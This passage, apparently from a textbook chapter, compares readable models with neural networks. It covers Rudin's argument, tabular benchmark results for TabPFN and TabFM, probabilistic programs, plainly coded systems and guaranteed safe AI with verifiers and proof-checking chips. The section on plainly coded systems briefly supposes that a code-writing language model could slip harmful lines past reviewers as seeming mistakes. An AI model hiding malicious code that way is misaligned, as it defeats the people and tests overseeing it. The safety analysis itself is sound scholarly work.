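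Rudin's position is strongest as a claim about where the burden of proof should lie. For a table of criminal records, the effort of trying a sparse model first is small compared with the harm a hidden fault can do. Developers still have to test whether the sparse model is as accurate in each case.

### The newest results on tables

Large comparisons of methods on tabular data have changed a lot since Rudin wrote. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets, hand-picked from 1,053. With ordinary tuning, CatBoost, a kind of boosted trees, came first. When several tuned versions of each model were combined, neural networks moved slightly ahead. The linear model, nearest neighbours and an additive model made of boosted trees all finished outside the top four.

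On the smaller datasets, the best results came from tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of other tables. The best known, TabPFN, trains on artificial tables from a generator its developers wrote. A user gives it the training records and a new case together, and it outputs a prediction without changing any of its weights.

These models have improved quickly. In May 2026, *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported that its strongest version beat every competing single model on TabArena by more than 200 points. By September, Google's TabFM had overtaken that version, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), which introduced the next TabPFN. Some of the September results were:

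| Model | Type | Elo rating | Average room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1866 | 7.0% |
| TabFM | Foundation model | 1780 | 6.1% |
| RealMLP, tuned and combined | Neural network | 1474 | 14.3% |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | Boosted trees | 1404 | 16.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned and combined | Boosted trees | 1394 | 16.1% |

Elo ratings reflect how often one model beats another. A lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time, and TabPFN-3.5's slightly larger lead over LightGBM means it should win on about 93% of tasks. But the ratings don't measure the size of the difference in error. A model whose error is always 20.0% would beat one whose error is always 20.1% every time. The last column is more useful because it measures how much the error would fall if the user switched to the best model for each dataset. For LightGBM, an error of 0.200 would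 fall to about 0.167. TabFM has a lower rating than TabPFN-3.5 but would gain less from switching.

These measurements come from Prior Labs, which sells access to TabPFN. *Beyond IID* is a partial check on them, although some of its authors also work for Prior Labs or develop competing models. In its tests, a foundation model was significantly better than everything else on half of the 142 datasets. Tuned trees and ordinary neural networks still led on datasets with more than 100,000 rows and on test cases from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs reports that its September model narrows these gaps but does not close them on the full benchmark.

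These results make it harder to assume that the loss from choosing a simpler model is always negligible. If boosted trees now have clear room for improvement on ordinary tables, many simpler models probably do too. But the results don't directly refute Rudin. The September table leaves out linear and additive models, so it doesn't show what a bank would lose by choosing one. The TabArena experiments use each dataset as it stands, whereas Rudin's claim is about analysts who read a model, repair the data and try again.

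The choice of method also affects control, which accuracy doesn't measure. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, and every prediction depends on them and on the bank's whole training table, so nobody can read it as they can read three rules. But deleting a customer's record should be easy, because the network's weights come from artificial tables and the bank can simply remove the row and run the network again. In this respect, TabPFN-3.5 is more like a nearest-neighbour method than an ordinary deep network.

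### Where simple models do not compete

Readable models depend on meaningful features. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself, and neither does the 400th letter of an essay. A linear model or a short list of rules can therefore do little with a photograph until another system, nearly always a neural network, turns the pixels into features such as wheels or petals. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, though she thinks builders can give these networks some readable structure without losing accuracy.

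Board games show the limits of hand-written systems. Deep Blue searched through chess moves using rules that people could follow. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, explains that this approach failed for Go, which has a larger board, longer games and far too many positions to search. AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016 by combining a search with a neural network that suggested which moves to examine. People can still follow the search, but not how the network picks out promising moves. Sublime's survey also finds neural networks at the centre of image generators and chatbots.

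Chess is a more encouraging case. Stockfish, a leading chess program, used no neural network until 2020. By then its rating had risen by more than 700 points while its code stayed about the same length, so hand-written programs can become far better than any human without becoming unmanageably long. Its developers still added a network, because the program played better with one.

### Probabilistic programs

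Some researchers want to build general AI from parts that people can understand. One approach uses probabilistic programs, which describe the steps, some of them random, that could have produced the data. A program for medical records might first choose a disease, then choose symptoms that depend on it. To diagnose a patient, the computer works backwards from the symptoms.

Readable pieces help when people know which pieces a problem needs, as the replies to Wentworth pointed out. For a large subject, a search has to find the program, which is itself a form of learning. Working backwards to an explanation can also take too long, so builders often train a neural network to guess likely ones.

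The program can partly correct the network's guesses. If the network proposes explanation z with probability q(z), and the program gives z and the data x together a probability of p(x, z), each guess gets the weight

p(x, z) / q(z).

An explanation that the network proposes too often therefore counts for less each time, but one that it never proposes gets no weight. If the network has learned never to propose a rare disease, the diagnosis will leave it out, even if the program describes the disease clearly.

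TabPFN takes this arrangement to an extreme. People wrote a generator of artificial tables that describes how data might arise, and the network learned to do all the inference from data back to the process that produced it. People can read the generator, but the system no longer uses it when it makes a prediction.

### Plainly coded systems

Another proposal is to have language models write AI systems as ordinary code. The models would add one feature at a time, and people and other programs would review and test each change. The finished system would contain no neural networks, or only small ones for narrow jobs such as recognising a petal.

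The language model that writes the code is itself a large neural network, so reviewers can't assume it is trustworthy. In contests to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, programmers have shown that a harmful line can pass for an honest mistake. Automatic tests aren't enough either, since GenProg's sorting program passed its tests without sorting correctly.

Strict coding rules would help by excluding many programs that are hard to analyse. For example, one standard for spacecraft software requires every loop to have a limit that a checking tool can confirm, except loops meant to run forever.

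Size also makes a system harder to understand, but not necessarily impossible. A large operating system has roughly 100 million lines of code. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 100 working years to read it, so a hundred people could do it in a year. They could divide the work because programmers keep the parts of such a system fairly separate, but nobody has a comparable way to divide up the weights of a language model.

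It isn't clear that plain code can do what large networks do. In an early prototype, small networks recognised parts of a flower, and a readable structure combined their results. The prototype identified flowers with under 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for an ordinary small network. One rough prototype can't settle the matter, but its builders still used learned networks for the hardest step, recognising the parts of the flower.

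### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach in 2024, called "guaranteed safe AI". In it, a world model describes how actions affect the world, a specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system's actions will meet the specification according to the world model.

An insulin pump makes a small example. Suppose the world model states that each unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by 20 to 40 points, and the specification is that blood sugar must never fall below 70. If it is now 190, a dose of d units is safe when

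190 − 40d ≥ 70,

so the largest safe dose is 3 units. A neural network can choose the dose. If it proposes 4 units, the verifier rejects the dose. Nobody has to understand the network, because the guarantee depends only on one line of arithmetic.

If the patient has been exercising, each unit might lower her blood sugar by 50 points. Three units would then take it down to 40, which is dangerous. The proof would still be correct, but it relied on a world model that underestimated how much insulin lowers her blood sugar. The specification can fail too. It sets no upper limit on blood sugar, so a pump that never gives insulin would satisfy it.

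Doctors can write and correct the world model for an insulin pump, but a general AI would need a model of far more. *ASI Safety*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes Dalrymple's earlier plan, in which future language models would write a highly realistic simulation of the world. The world model would then depend on learning again, which brings back the problem of behaviour outside the data. A system that searches for good plans may also find ones that look good only because the simulation is too optimistic. The specification brings back the problem of proxy objectives, because nobody knows how to write down every outcome that people would reject.

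In a related plan by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, an AI would have to supply a proof with each program, and special chips would not run a program without one. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a short program can check each step, so the AI that finds the proof can be opaque. However, the chip can confirm only that the proof follows from its assumptions.

*ASI Safety* says that all these plans are far from complete, would make AI more expensive to build, and would require international cooperation. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has supported work on Dalrymple's plan, but the leading general systems of 2026 are still large neural networks, and none has a proof that it will behave safely in the world.

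### Does structure survive generality?

Supporters of these plans argue that structure reduces how much people have to inspect. With the insulin pump, people can ignore the network and check a range of numbers and a limit. Even a flawed world model has an advantage over a flawed network, because an expert who reads "20 to 40 points" can object that exercise changes the range. Readers of a proof can also see which assumptions to doubt.

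Sceptics answer that this works because the pump does only one task. Moving a general system's knowledge from a network into a program or a world model would again produce an enormous structure whose parts nobody chose, which is the difficulty raised in the replies to Wentworth.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a safety check needs all that knowledge. A rule that a robot arm must stop when someone enters its cage clearly doesn't. It requires no model of the person's intentions, and it protects people whatever method controls the arm. But checking medical advice for harm does require medical knowledge, because the same dose can cure one patient and kill another. For tasks like that, the checker needs almost as much knowledge as the system it checks.

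Some supporters would therefore combine many narrow systems, each with its own small model and limits, instead of building one general system. People could inspect the narrow systems one at a time, but they would still have to study how the systems affect one another, as with the two shops' pricing rules.
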